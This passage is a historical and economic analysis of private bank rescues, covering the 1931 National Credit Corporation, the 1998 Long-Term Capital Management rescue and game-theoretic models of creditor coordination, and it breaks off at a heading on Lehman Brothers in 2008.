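In September 1931 Britain left the gold standard, and foreigners began converting dollars into gold while American depositors were withdrawing cash. Fewer than a third of the country's banks belonged to the Federal Reserve, and the Reserve Banks could lend only on a narrow range of assets. President Herbert Hoover wanted the banks to deal with the crisis themselves. On October 4 he met 19 New York bankers at the Treasury secretary's apartment in Washington and asked for a $500 million pool that would lend on other sound assets.

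Olson writes in *The End of Voluntarism* that the bankers had agreed on the drive from New York not to start the pool, because they thought the government should do the lending. They gave way after Hoover promised to ask Congress for a public lender if the pool failed to steady the banks within two months. In *A Failure or "A Very Great Public Service"?* (1999), Coquillette is less sure that they made this a condition, but Hoover confirmed the promise in a letter the next day. The bankers therefore started the pool knowing that the government might replace it.

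The pool was a company, the National Credit Corporation, which could sell up to $1 billion of its own notes. Banks were expected to buy half of them. To join, a bank promised an amount equal to 2 percent of its deposits, and it could then apply for a loan. Local committees of bankers judged the applications and the collateral.

Later writers disagree about the corporation's status. An article in *Financial History* (2023) calls it a voluntary affiliate of the New York Clearing House that raised only 30 percent of its $500 million. Olson describes a separate company, citing the certificate of incorporation of October 13, 1931, and the debenture agreement. Its board had twelve bankers, one from each Federal Reserve district. The 30 percent probably refers to the first pledge of $150 million from New York's clearinghouse banks, since nationwide subscriptions reached $449 million by January.

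It was a private rescue because the banks supplied the money and would have borne the losses, but it had close ties to the state. The Treasury agreed to accept its notes as collateral for public deposits, and its head office was in rented space in the New York Fed's building, as Time's *Breathing Spell* reported.

Bank failures fell after Hoover announced the plan, and the corporation's officers took this as a reason to postpone the first collection from members. They hoped to dissolve the corporation without lending much. By the end of 1931 it had lent only about $10 million, a third of it to three banks in Iowa. It lent about $135 million more in the next three weeks. By January 22, 1932, when Hoover signed the law creating the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, it had lent $145 million to 644 banks.

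Olson attributes the slow start to fear of frozen collateral, assets that nobody would buy. The bankers had hoped that Congress would let the Reserve Banks lend on a wider range of assets, so that the corporation could exchange its collateral for cash. Democrats in Congress resisted, and strong banks risked holding weak banks' loans for years. Melvin Traylor, who ran the First National Bank of Chicago, told senators that the pool would end up with $500 million in slow assets and that financing these was the government's job.

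Coquillette puts more weight on paperwork. The Chicago office wanted up to three copies of each form, and the secretary of the Iowa committee kept two shifts of typists working from 7 a.m. to 3 a.m. Paperwork may explain the autumn delay, but it probably does not explain the whole January rush. By January, as Coquillette also points out, bankers expected the new federal lender to take over their doubtful loans, and they lent most freely once they no longer expected to bear the risk.

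Hoover dismissed the corporation as a failure in his memoirs, but Coquillette considers it a qualified success. Only 28 of the 644 borrowers had closed by January 22, though many of the loans were only a few weeks old. Another 770 banks failed after the corporation began. The banks that suspended between August 1931 and January 1932 had held $1.45 billion in deposits, ten times as much as the corporation lent. In Iowa it lent less than $6 million in all, while the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, using the same local committees, lent about $22 million there by June.

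### Did the Federal Reserve discourage private help?

Friedman and Schwartz argue that the Federal Reserve made strong banks less willing to act together. Under the old system, they think, banks would have restricted cash payments in late 1930, as they had in 1907, and this would have stopped the forced selling that ruined so many other banks. But each strong bank knew it could borrow from a Reserve Bank if it got into trouble, so it worried less about the others. People also assumed that the new system had made restriction unnecessary. *On Milton Friedman's Ninetieth Birthday* (2002), a speech by Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, restates the argument and adds that the big banks were glad to see small competitors disappear.

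The bankers' demand for a public lender in October 1931 and the timing of their loans both fit this account. The case of the Bank of United States fits less well. Broderick reminded the bankers that they had saved two of the city's largest private banking houses weeks earlier. Seven or eight years before, they had rescued a big trust company at many times the cost. The Federal Reserve existed on both occasions, so its presence alone cannot explain why they refused to save the bank in December 1930. They probably cared more about the bank's mortgages.

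Big banks had left outsiders to fail before, as when the clearinghouse refused to help Knickerbocker Trust in 1907. Moen and Tallman think the Federal Reserve acted like a clearinghouse in the early 1930s, trying to protect its members while thousands of state banks outside the system closed.

The old clearinghouse also probably would not have restricted payments as early as December 1930. New York's banks restricted payments in 1893 and 1907 when they were losing reserves. In December 1930 brokers in the city could renew their call loans at 2 to 2.3 percent, which does not suggest a shortage of cash, though the Federal Reserve may have helped keep rates low. The case that the clearinghouse would have restricted payments is stronger for September 1931, when foreigners were withdrawing gold and Americans were withdrawing currency.

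Other economists blame the way the Federal Reserve lent. In *The Federal Reserve and Financial Regulation* (2013), Gorton and Metrick credit the Fed with preventing a panic in the early 1920s. Afterward, the Fed discouraged banks from borrowing and deliberately attached a stigma to its loans. Some New York banks avoided these loans in 1931, reportedly because they feared that Europeans would see borrowing as a sign of weakness. The Manhattan Institute also points to the Fed's exclusion of nonmember banks and its narrow collateral rules.

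This explanation is compatible with Friedman and Schwartz's. A public lender that lent freely could have displaced private rescues without much harm, but the Federal Reserve gave strong banks a reason to leave rescues to it and then lent too little.

The delay mattered because the banks' problems changed. *The Collapse of the United States Banking System during the Great Depression* (Richardson 2007) uses archival records to study why banks got into trouble. Runs and the links between banks spread the first panics in the fall of 1930, when emergency loans could have helped most. As the Depression deepened and assets lost value, insolvency became the main threat, and emergency loans could save fewer banks.

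In December 1931 a director of the New York Fed suggested that the banks could suspend cash payments again, as in 1907. The one difficulty he saw was that the Reserve Banks could not suspend. In March 1933 the country's banks restricted payments, and the Reserve Banks joined them.

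## September 1998: the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

By 1998 the Federal Reserve could lend freely to American banks, and deposit insurance had made runs on them rare. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund, had no such protection. Hedge funds were lightly regulated investment partnerships open only to wealthy people and institutions. The fund had no depositors, but more than 75 firms had lent to it or traded with it, and by September they had reason to run. The New York Fed called the largest of them together, and 14 put about $3.6 billion of their own money into the fund.

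### A bet on two bonds

John Meriwether founded the firm after running a very profitable bond-trading group at Salomon Brothers, and its fund began trading in February 1994. His partners included Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1997, and David Mullins, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve. The partners looked for pairs of similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that they would come back together.

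*How Salesmanship and Brainpower Failed to Save Long-Term Capital* (Siconolfi, Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) describes one of the fund's early trades. In 1994, US Treasury bonds with 29½ years left to run looked cheap compared with 30-year bonds. The two were almost the same investment, so the partners expected their prices to converge. The fund bought $2 billion of the 29½-year bonds and sold short $2 billion of the 30-year bonds, meaning it sold borrowed bonds that it would have to buy back later. If all bond prices fell, the gain on the short sale would roughly offset the loss on the bonds the fund owned. The fund would make money if the gap between the two prices narrowed and lose if it widened.

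Six months later the fund took a profit of $25 million. This was only 1.25 percent of $2 billion, but the fund had tied up just $12 million of its own capital, so it had tripled its money. If the gap had widened by 0.6 percent of the bonds' value, the fund would have lost that $12 million.

Trades like this earned investors about 43 percent in 1995 and 41 percent in 1996, after fees. At the end of 1997, with good trades harder to find, the fund returned $2.7 billion to its investors but kept its positions. That left it with assets of 28 times its capital, according to *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress. Some Wall Street firms had borrowed just as heavily, including Goldman Sachs at 34 times its capital and Merrill Lynch at 30, but they had steadier assets and more varied income.

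At 28 to 1, a fund has $28 of assets for each $1 of capital. If the assets lose 2 percent, the fund has $27.44 of assets and 44 cents of capital, a ratio of 62 to 1. To get back to 28 to 1 without new capital, it would have to sell 55 percent of its assets, and its selling would push prices further against it.

In July 1998 Salomon began closing out similar trades, which widened some of the gaps the fund had bet would narrow. On August 17 Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold riskier bonds and bought Treasuries, so the gaps widened in one market after another. The fund's bets were spread across many countries but were mostly versions of the same bet. It lost $550 million on August 21 and 44 percent of its capital that month.

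The fund then sold assets as fast as it could. *A Hedge Fund Falters, So the Fed Persuades Big Banks* (Raghavan and Pacelle, 1998) reports that the fund's positions fell from more than $125 billion at the end of August to a little over $80 billion on September 23, while its capital fell from $2.3 billion to about $600 million. The ratio of positions to capital therefore rose from about 54 to more than 130, even though the fund had sold more than a third of its assets.

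### Why the creditors feared a rush

In an ordinary American bankruptcy, a judge stops creditors from seizing the debtor's assets. *How a Big Hedge Fund Marketed Its Expertise, Shrouded Its Risks* (Lipin, Murray and Schlesinger, 1998) explains that the law made an exception for two kinds of contract that the fund used heavily. These were repurchase agreements, which are short-term loans secured on bonds, and swaps, which are a type of derivative (a contract whose payments depend on the price of something else). If the fund defaulted, its counterparties, the firms on the other side of these contracts, could end them immediately and sell the collateral.

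The fund often did one half of a trade with one bank and the other half with another. Suppose Bank A has financed the 29½-year bonds the fund bought, and Bank B has lent it the 30-year bonds it sold. If the fund defaults, A sells the 29½-year bonds and B buys 30-year bonds to replace the ones it lent. Their trades widen the price gap that ruined the fund, so everyone else who has made the same bet loses money.

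Lipin and colleagues report that several banks discussed closing out their trades before the Fed stepped in, which would have cost most of them only a few million dollars in fees if the others had stayed. The head of one bank told them that if any firm decided to "cut and run," everyone's collateral would start to lose value. Depositors at an uninsured bank face the same problem, because each can leave safely only if the others stay.

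The creditors had helped create this situation. GAO found that they had sometimes required no initial margin, which amounts to lending with no haircut, and that most had relied on collateral without studying the fund's strategy. Each creditor knew only about its own trades with the fund. Bank examiners missed the danger because they looked at what each bank stood to lose after collateral, and by that measure the fund was a small risk.

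### September 18 to 23

William McDonough, the president of the New York Fed, described the rescue to a House committee a week after it was agreed. By his account (McDonough 1998), he called senior people on Wall Street on Friday, September 18, to ask about the markets in general, and they all brought up the fund. The fund's partners had been looking for new investors since late August and had found none. On the 18th, they offered to show the New York Fed their positions.

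On Sunday a team led by Peter Fisher, who ran the New York Fed's markets group, visited the fund in Greenwich, Connecticut, with an official from the Treasury. They learned that its positions were much larger than other traders had imagined. They had to take the partners' word for this, because the Fed had no authority over hedge funds and did not examine the books. On Monday the fund lost another $500 million.

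Early on Tuesday, September 22, Fisher met representatives of Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which he thought knew the most about the fund and had the strongest interest in a solution. The Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. The four firms set up three working groups. One looked at whether the firms could take the fund's bond positions onto their own books, and another did the same for its share positions. By the afternoon both groups had concluded that the firms could not, which is plausible given that the fund had about 60,000 trades on its books. The third group proposed that the creditors buy into the fund together, which everyone agreed to treat as a last resort.

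That evening the four firms presented the plan to a larger group of creditors at the New York Fed. Merrill's president, Herbert Allison, asked 16 firms for $250 million each, or $4 billion in all. Some executives objected that their firms did not all have the same amount at stake. Jon Corzine of Goldman Sachs replied that nobody could tell from the fund's books who had the most to lose. The meeting ended at about 11 p.m. without a deal.

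Shortly before the talks were due to resume at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, one of the four firms told McDonough that another group of investors was about to make an offer. He called one of the investors to confirm it, and the meeting adjourned at about 10:50. The bidders were Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, the insurer American International Group, and Goldman Sachs, which was also taking part in the talks. They offered the fund's owners $250 million and planned to put another $3.75 billion into the fund. The fund received the offer at about 11:30 and had until 12:30 to accept. It did not accept, and the bidders withdrew.

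The creditors met again shortly after 1 p.m. and talked for five hours. Raghavan and Pacelle report that each firm in turn said what it would pay. Most offered $250 million, and a few offered about $100 million, which left the group about $500 million short. After a break, some executives put pressure on the firms that had offered less, without success. In the end, the 11 largest contributors added $50 million each. GAO's *Responses to Questions Concerning Long-Term Capital Management and Related Events* (2000) gives the final shares:

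| Firm | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Bankers Trust, Barclays, Chase Manhattan, Credit Suisse First Boston, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan, Merrill Lynch, Morgan Stanley Dean Witter, Salomon Smith Barney, UBS | $300 million each |
| Société Générale | $125 million |
| Lehman Brothers, Paribas | $100 million each |
| Bear Stearns, Crédit Agricole | None |
| Total | $3,625 million |

Bear Stearns's refusal to contribute nearly upset the deal. It processed the fund's trades, so the other firms wondered whether it knew something they didn't. Its chief executive, James Cayne, told them that processing the trades already exposed it to a much bigger risk than the $250 million to $300 million each firm was being asked to contribute. Merrill's chairman, David Komansky, spoke to Cayne during a break and assured the others that his decision did not signal a hidden problem. Komansky also persuaded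 them to accept only $100 million from Lehman, because credit-rating agencies had recently been scrutinizing that firm.

Long-Term Capital Management's creditors had more to lose by refusing a rescue in 1998 than the banks that declined to save the Bank of United States in 1930. These creditors already had claims on the fund, and many had made similar bets.

### What the 14 firms got

The 14 firms that rescued the fund in 1998 bought shares in it, whereas the clearinghouse banks of the nineteenth century had made secured loans to one another. Shares rank behind debts, so if the fund had kept losing money, the firms would have lost their new investment before any lender lost a dollar. Their money therefore also protected the claims of Bear Stearns and Crédit Agricole, which had contributed nothing to the rescue.

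In return, the firms received 90 percent of the fund and control of it. A new company with a director from each firm took charge, and six of the firms sent people to work full-time in the fund's offices. The firms could set the fund's strategy and pay and decide whom it hired and fired. The old partners kept managing the trades under the firms' supervision, for an annual fee of 1 percent and a share of any profits above a set return. The firms could also buy half of the management company for a token sum.

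The old investors kept the other 10 percent, worth about $400 million. The 16 partners' stakes had fallen from $1.6 billion early in the year to $30 million by November. Four of them owed nearly $43 million on personal loans. One asked the new owners to help pay off these loans with the rescue money, and Corzine was among those who refused.

By the end of June 1999 the fund had gained 14.1 percent since the rescue. In July it announced that it would return $1 billion to the 14 firms and about $300 million to outside investors who had been in the fund before the rescue, according to CNNfn's *Pay back for LTCM* (1999). It paid the firms another $1.6 billion in September and $925 million in December. GAO states that this returned everything they had invested, though the published amounts add up to about $100 million less. The fund's companies then went into liquidation, and several partners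 started a new fund.

The full repayment suggests that the fund's assets were worth more to an owner who could wait than they would have fetched in September 1998. But nobody could be sure of that at the time, and the 14 firms might have lost their whole investment if the gaps had kept widening for another few months.

### How far the New York Fed went

McDonough told Congress that "not one penny of public money was spent or committed." The New York Fed offered no guarantee either. Its officials were in the room on Tuesday evening while the four firms worked out the terms, but they did not take part in the working groups or discuss the terms with the fund or the firms.

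They did choose whom to invite, provide the room, and warn the creditors what a sudden collapse might do. McDonough also suspended the talks while the fund considered the rival offer. When one of the fund's officials called him about legal problems with that offer, he replied that the creditors' plan might never come together and that "a bird in the hand is worth two in the bush." He later testified that this was as close to the edge as a central banker should go.

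GAO found no evidence that the Fed had directly pressured any firm to join the rescue, and the firms described the Fed as an "honest broker." But GAO thought that a call from the Fed might have put indirect pressure on them. The Fed supervised three of the firms, Bankers Trust, Chase and J.P. Morgan, and each paid the full $300 million. All but one of the 14 firms were primary dealers, which trade government bonds with the Fed. At least ten had applications, some for mergers, that needed the Fed's approval then or later.

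Two firms refused, and one of them, Bear Stearns, was also a primary dealer. Their refusals are weak evidence of how free a bank felt to decline when the Fed examined its books and might soon rule on its merger. The firms also had good commercial reasons to join, and most told GAO they had feared what a collapse would do to markets. The Fed's position probably mattered most in getting their chief executives into one room and keeping them there. New York Fed officials told GAO that the creditors would probably not have worked together without them.

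*Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich, 2007) quotes a similar explanation that Scholes later gave from the fund's side. He said that some firms that owed the fund collateral were withholding it because that served their interests, and that some of its creditors were claiming a right to be paid first. Scholes thought the fund would have had to file for bankruptcy if the Fed had not acted quickly to stop this. He had an obvious interest in defending the rescue, but a firm that expects its customer to fail soon has reason to hold on to what it owes.

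### The interest-rate cuts

The Federal Reserve also lowered its main interest rate by a quarter of a point on September 29, the day after the 14 firms signed the agreement, and by another quarter point, to 5 percent, on October 15.

Haubrich read the transcripts to see how much the fund influenced these decisions. At the September meeting Donald Kohn, a senior Fed economist, cited the fund's near failure when he set out the case for a half-point cut, but the committee chose the smaller cut. In October the members mentioned the fund, though it does not seem to have been a major reason for their decision. They were responding to a wider flight from risk, which would have worried them even if the fund had never existed.

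The cuts still helped the fund's new owners. A committee of central bankers at the Bank for International Settlements later listed the cuts, especially the one in October, among four main factors that started the recovery in financial markets. The fund had bet on such a recovery. McDonough was right that the rescue itself used no public money, but the Fed's policy probably made the investment safer. The rescue alone did not calm markets, which remained unsettled for weeks afterward.

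### Was the rescue needed?

McDonough expected a sudden collapse to cost some of the fund's counterparties several billion dollars in all. He said these losses alone would not have justified getting involved. He was more worried that the resulting price changes would also hurt investors who had never dealt with the fund, and that some credit markets might stop working "for a period of one or more days and maybe longer." That would make it more expensive for American businesses to borrow. He added that he might have judged differently if markets had not just been through the shock of August.

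Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, put the chance of a general breakdown at "significantly below 50 percent" but still high enough to worry about. Even at those odds, a rescue could make sense if a breakdown would have done enough damage.

Economists had no agreed way to check such a judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999), written for members of Congress, sorts them into three camps. Some think financial crises only reflect problems in the real economy, so regulators should mostly leave markets to adjust. They would see little reason for the Fed to step in, however large the fund was. Others blame flaws that regulators can correct, such as poor disclosure. A third group thinks financial markets are unstable by nature because investors sometimes panic, and most regulators act as if this were true.

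Haubrich describes research by Kho, Lee and Stulz (2000) on the share prices of four banks that later attended the meetings at the New York Fed. When news of the fund's losses came out in early September, these banks' shares fell, while those of banks with no exposure rose. Investors could apparently tell the two groups apart, which makes a blind panic over all banks less likely. But the exposed banks' shares did poorly again when the rescue was announced, so investors had probably not known how much these banks had at stake.

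Furfine (2001), in *The costs and benefits of moral suasion*, studied overnight loans between banks, which carry no collateral. Nobody publishes a list of these loans, so Furfine identified them by matching payments. If Bank A sent Bank B $10 million on Tuesday and got back $10,001,527.78 on Wednesday, that was a loan at 5.5 percent a year. Furfine found 781,675 such loans in 1998. A bank that others think may fail within days usually cannot borrow this way at any interest rate. The nine commercial banks among the 14 rescuers borrowed less as the crisis peaked, but they also lent more, which suggests that they did not need the money. Other banks were still willing to lend to these nine, and so evidently did not expect them to fail.

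This is good evidence that the rescue did not save any large bank from failure, but weaker evidence against McDonough, who worried mainly that markets would stop functioning. The lenders also did not know how large the fund's positions were, and Furfine notes that they may have expected the government to protect big banks anyway.

Region Focus (2009), a magazine of the Richmond Fed, cites estimates that a collapse would have cost about 17 banks a total of $3 billion to $5 billion, or up to $300 million each. Eleven firms paid about as much to prevent the collapse as they might have lost directly from it. This made sense only if they expected to get much of the money back or feared larger losses on their other trades.

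### The alternatives

Haubrich reviews two alternatives to the rescue, Buffett's offer and letting the fund fail while the Fed lent to any banks that were hurt. He also quotes at length from the best-known attack on the rescue, Dowd's *Too Big to Fail?* (1999), a paper for the free-market Cato Institute. Dowd called the Fed's intervention "misguided and unnecessary because LTCM would not have failed anyway."

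Dowd thought the fund's managers had turned Buffett down because they were confident of getting a better deal from the creditors, which they did. Buffett's group would have paid the owners $250 million and left them with no stake or control. The creditors' plan left the owners with a stake of about $400 million in the fund, and the partners kept their jobs. Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, complained that the government had ended up siding with one group of private bidders against another.

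The fund's officials told GAO that they refused because they could not legally sell the fund without the approval of its investors, which they could not get in an hour. Roger Lowenstein, who wrote a history of the fund, adds that the offer was for the management company, which did not include the portfolio Buffett wanted, and that a lawyer for the bidders withdrew the offer. According to GAO, Berkshire's representatives could not change the terms. Region Focus, however, says Meriwether could probably have accepted if he had wanted to, since lawyers often sort out such details after a deal.

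The legal problem was real, but the partners had little reason to try hard to solve it while their creditors were waiting at the New York Fed with another plan. McDonough had warned them that this plan might fail, but by organizing the talks he had unintentionally made Buffett's offer easier to refuse.

Dowd's claim that the fund would have survived without the creditors is harder to accept. Raghavan and Pacelle's sources said the fund could not have met the next day's margin calls, which are demands for more collateral. Every other investor it approached had said no. The claim therefore depends on Buffett's group coming back within a day with a better-drafted offer, which was possible but not something McDonough could count on.

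If nobody had bought the fund, the Fed could have stayed out of the negotiations, let the fund go bankrupt, and then lent to sound banks that needed cash, much as Bagehot had recommended. Haubrich doubts that this would have prevented a fire sale of derivatives, because a loan helps a bank pay its own debts but does not stop it from selling the fund's collateral. Five of the 14 firms were not commercial banks, so the Fed's ordinary loans would not have reached them. Bankruptcy would have been further complicated because the management company was registered in Delaware and the fund in the Cayman Islands. Franklin Edwards, an economist who had examined the lending option sympathetically, concluded that it was "almost certainly not" the most efficient way to help.

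The rescue seems a reasonable choice given what McDonough knew on September 23, but no one can show that it was necessary. Buffett's offer would have been better for the public, because it would have given the fund about as much new capital without the Fed having to arrange a rescue by the fund's creditors.

### What lenders came to expect

Greenspan told Congress he did not see how the rescue had increased moral hazard in any material way. McDonough, testifying beside him, said it had, but that the state of the markets justified the rescue.

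The fund's partners were not protected from their mistakes, and few hedge fund managers would have envied them. But the creditors, who had lent too much on easy terms, recovered both their loans and the money they put into the rescue. UBS was an exception, because it had also invested in the fund and lost about $680 million. Fleming and Liu argue in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, an essay for the Federal Reserve's history site, that making creditors pay limited the moral hazard. The moral hazard was smaller than it would have been after a rescue at public expense, but the creditors still avoided the losses they would have taken in a bankruptcy.

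Furfine looked for signs that the rescue had led lenders to expect more help from the Fed. After it, large banks that had not been involved with the fund could borrow overnight more cheaply than before the crisis. Lenders may have concluded that the Fed would not let a big bank fail, or they may have learned that these banks had no money in the fund. The data cannot separate the two explanations.

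In *Bailout of Long-Term Capital ... A Bad Precedent?*, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that the financial crisis of 2008 "might not be quite so bad" if regulators had worried less about protecting the fund's creditors. He argued that lenders had come to believe the Fed would cover their losses on loans to unsound firms. A reply published by the Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether letting the fund fail would have ended moral hazard, since it was an unregulated hedge fund and not a bank. Lenders could still have expected the government to save a large bank.

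## Why creditors join or refuse: the models, and the attempts of 2008 and 2023

If lenders came to expect more help from the state after 1998, the next private rescue would be harder to arrange. Suppose ten creditors would each lose $400 million if a firm failed in disorder, and a rescue would cost them $3 billion in total. Together they would save $1 billion by paying for the rescue.

| Creditors who pay | Cost to each | Better than losing $400 million? |
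|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 million | Yes |
| 9 | $333 million | Yes |
| 8 | $375 million | Yes |
| 7 | $429 million | No |

Two creditors can refuse without sinking the rescue, and each of the ten would like to be one of them.

Let p be the probability that the state pays if the creditors fail to agree. If the talks break down, a creditor expects to lose (1 − p) × $400 million. Joining at a cost of $300 million is worthwhile only if that expected loss is more than $300 million, so p must be below 25 percent. If two others have already refused and joining costs $375 million, p must be below 6.25 percent. Each refusal therefore means that a smaller chance of public money is enough to make the remaining creditors refuse too.

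This assumes that one more refusal would end the talks. Suppose instead that the state will certainly not help, that each of the other nine creditors will join with a probability of 90 percent, and that those who join split the cost. The tenth creditor's decision matters only if exactly seven others join, which has a 17 percent chance of happening. By joining, it would pay about $310 million on average to avoid an expected loss of $69 million. It should therefore refuse, and if the other creditors reason the same way, none of them will pay.

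With the same total loss spread over 100 creditors, each would lose $40 million and owe $30 million toward the rescue. The limit on p is still 25 percent, but now 25 creditors can refuse safely. If each creditor joins with 90 percent probability, the chance that any one creditor's decision matters is less than one in 100,000.

An organizer could avoid this problem by choosing eight of the ten creditors, asking each for $375 million, and calling off the rescue if any refused. But it is hard to convince the creditors that the organizer would call it off.

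### Leitner: links in place of promises

Leitner's *Financial Networks* (2004) argues that banks may help one another without having promised to, if they would otherwise fail together. In the model, no bank can commit in advance to helping another. Each bank has a project that costs $1 and returns R dollars, but the project fails unless every bank linked to that bank also invests.

Suppose Bank 1 has $2 and Bank 2 has nothing. If they are not linked, Bank 1 invests one dollar, which pays back R, and keeps the other, ending up with R + 1. Giving the spare dollar to Bank 2 would leave Bank 1 with only R, so it refuses. If they are linked, Bank 1's project is worthless unless Bank 2 invests too. Bank 1 can then either keep its $2 or give Bank 2 one dollar, invest the other, and end up with R, so it helps if R is at least 2.

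In a larger group, no bank will put in more than R, because that is all it stands to gain from its project. If bank i has eᵢ dollars, a group of n linked banks survives only if

min(e₁, R) + min(e₂, R) + … + min(eₙ, R) ≥ n.

In a group of four banks with R equal to 2, two banks with $2 each can pay for all four projects. But if one bank has the whole $4, it will put in only $2, and all four fail even though the group has enough cash.

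Adding members spreads the risk, but each new member may also bring down the rest. In one of Leitner's examples, each bank has a 60 percent chance of having $1.50 to contribute and otherwise has nothing, so a bank on its own survives 60 percent of the time. By Leitner's formula, a group of three survives 65 percent of the time and a group of six only 54 percent.

Leitner cites the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management as an example, with the New York Fed as coordinator. But in the model a single refusal ends the rescue, and every bank then fails. In 1998 two firms refused but the others went ahead, and most of the creditors would probably have survived the fund's collapse. The model also has no state that might pay instead. It best describes a small group whose members would fail together.

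### When a rescue is worth the money

Creditors gain from a rescue only if failure would destroy value. Suppose a bank owes $100 and has assets of $90. If closing it costs nothing, the creditors get $90 and lose $10. They could save the bank by putting in $10, but they would be no better off. If a forced closure destroys a fifth of the assets, the creditors get only $72, so putting in $10 now prevents a loss of $28.

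Rogers and Veraart (2013), in *Failure and Rescue in an Interbank Network*, add such default costs to a standard model of debts between banks and study when a group of solvent banks has the means and the incentive to rescue failing banks by merging with them. Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz (2022) point out in *Bail-Ins and Bailouts* that such a merger need not benefit the shareholders of every bank that takes part. The model can therefore show that a rescue would benefit the group, but not that each member would agree to it.

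The rescuers must also decide whom to save. Egressy and Wattenhofer (2021), in *Bailouts in Financial Networks*, prove that this problem is NP-hard even for a single bank that cares only about its own value, so no known method is sure to solve large cases quickly. With 20 troubled banks, there are only about a million combinations, which a computer can check. In practice, missing information has probably mattered more than the difficulty of the computation, as it did in 1998.

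Creditors' willingness to join a rescue also depends on whether they can expect their money back. Suppose Bank A owes B $10 million, B owes C the same, and C owes A the same, and none can pay until it has been paid. If a lender gives A $10 million, A can pay B, B can pay C, C can pay A, and A can repay the lender. Offsetting the three debts, as a clearinghouse does, would have the same effect. But if A has also lost $10 million on bad loans, somebody has to bear that loss. Jackson and Pernoud (2020), in *Credit Freezes, Equilibrium Multiplicity, and Optimal Bailouts in Financial Networks*, show that, in general, a rescuer can recover all the money needed to break a self-fulfilling cycle of defaults, but not the money needed to stop defaults caused by real losses.

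### When creditors believe the state will not pay

Bernard, Capponi and Stiglitz add the state to the negotiation. A regulator first proposes how much each solvent bank should contribute and how much the public will add. The banks then decide simultaneously whether to accept. If some refuse, the regulator can cover the gap with public money, pay for the whole rescue, or let the failures happen. It cannot commit to a choice in advance, so it picks whichever option is least harmful at that point.

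The regulator's refusal to pay for a full rescue is credible if a collapse would do less harm than that rescue. Otherwise, the banks know that the regulator will pay, and they contribute nothing. When the refusal is credible, a bank will contribute provided that its payment is no more than it would lose in the collapse and that its own refusal would be enough to make the regulator abandon the rescue.

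The ten creditors from the first example illustrate this if we leave out fire sales. The firm is $3,000 million short, but its creditors would lose $4,000 million if it collapsed, so a collapse would destroy an extra $1,000 million. The regulator counts each public dollar as a cost of one dollar, and money from the creditors as only a transfer. It would rather accept the $1,000 million of damage than spend $3,000 million, so its threat is credible.

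Suppose six creditors agree to pay $400 million each, which leaves $600 million for the public. If one of them refuses, the public's share rises to $1,000 million. This is no better than a collapse, so the regulator walks away, and each of the six therefore has a reason to pay. A seventh does not, because the regulator would go ahead without it. The more widely the losses are spread, the less the creditors pay:

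| Number of creditors | Loss to each in a collapse | Creditors who pay | Private money | Public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 million | 1 | $3,000 million | None |
| 10 | $400 million | 6 | $2,400 million | $600 million |
| 100 | $40 million | 51 | $2,040 million | $960 million |

If the regulator could commit to spending nothing, it could get eight of the ten creditors to pay $375 million each, and the rescue would be fully private. But if the collapse would destroy $3,500 million, the regulator would rather pay the whole $3,000 million than allow the collapse, so no creditor would contribute.

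The pattern of debts between banks also affects whether the regulator's threat to let a bank fail is credible. When each bank has many creditors, the system absorbs small losses easily, so the regulator can let a bank fail. But the same links amplify large losses, so the threat becomes less credible as losses grow. With few links, the regulator may have to step in after a small loss, but its threat becomes more credible as losses grow.

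The model assumes that the regulator knows every bank's finances and can work out in advance what each will accept. The New York Fed lacked this knowledge in 1998. When the first round of offers fell short, most of the creditors raised theirs rather than treat every refusal as decisive, probably because they stood to lose more than they had first offered to pay.

### Spread-out debts and similar investments

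Bernard and colleagues' result favors concentrated debts, but Kanik's *From Lombard Street to Wall Street* finds that rescues paid for by creditors do the most good when banks owe one another moderate amounts, spread as widely as possible. After a large shock, the regulator in this model lets the first banks fail and tries only to protect the others. If debts are spread widely, each creditor can absorb its share of the loss, so there is less need for further rescues. Spreading debts can therefore reduce the number of banks that need help, but it can also make it harder to raise money for those that do.

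*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (Jackson and Pernoud, 2020), a review of this literature, reports that private rescues work best when banks have a moderate number of links and do not form separate clusters. A likely reason is that banks outside a cluster lose little when it fails, so only its own members have a reason to pay, and they may all be in trouble.

Banks may also make joint rescues harder by choosing similar investments. Jackson and Pernoud (2025) argue in *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks* that a bank gains most from being solvent when its partners can pay what they owe it, so it prefers assets that do well when theirs do. They cite German evidence that banks lend more to banks with portfolios like their own. The creditors with the strongest motive to rescue a firm may therefore have lost money on the same assets as the firm did.

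### A rescue that needs no agreement

*Systemic Risk in Financial Networks Revisited* (Donaldson, Piacentino and Yu, 2026) describes a way to make creditors pay without asking them. Suppose Banks A and B each owe the other $40 million, due next year. Outsiders will lend either bank up to $40 million against its other assets. Bank A suddenly needs $60 million.

If the two banks have canceled their debts against each other, A can raise only $40 million, and it fails. If the debts still stand, A can also pledge the $40 million that B owes it. It borrows $60 million from a new lender, who must be repaid first. Next year B pays its $40 million in full, but A has only $20 million left for B. In effect, B has given A $20 million without being asked.

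This removes free riding, because a creditor cannot stop a new lender from being repaid first. It works only if the old debts fall due after the emergency. If they are due at once, the usual results hold again, and canceling them makes the system safer. The checks that banks exchanged at a clearinghouse were due the same day, so offsetting them did not destroy any insurance of this kind.

In the model, the best arrangement is an uneven pattern of debts that directs the available cash to as many banks as it can save and lets the rest fail. Banks would be unlikely to form this pattern on their own, and would more likely form a network with a few large banks at the center, which gives too little protection in a crisis. Large debts of this kind can also keep a bank open when it should close. Most importantly, the arrangement requires that the troubled bank can still find a new lender willing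 to accept its collateral, and in September 2008 Lehman Brothers was losing the lenders it had.

### The Lehman weekend, September 12 to 15, 2008

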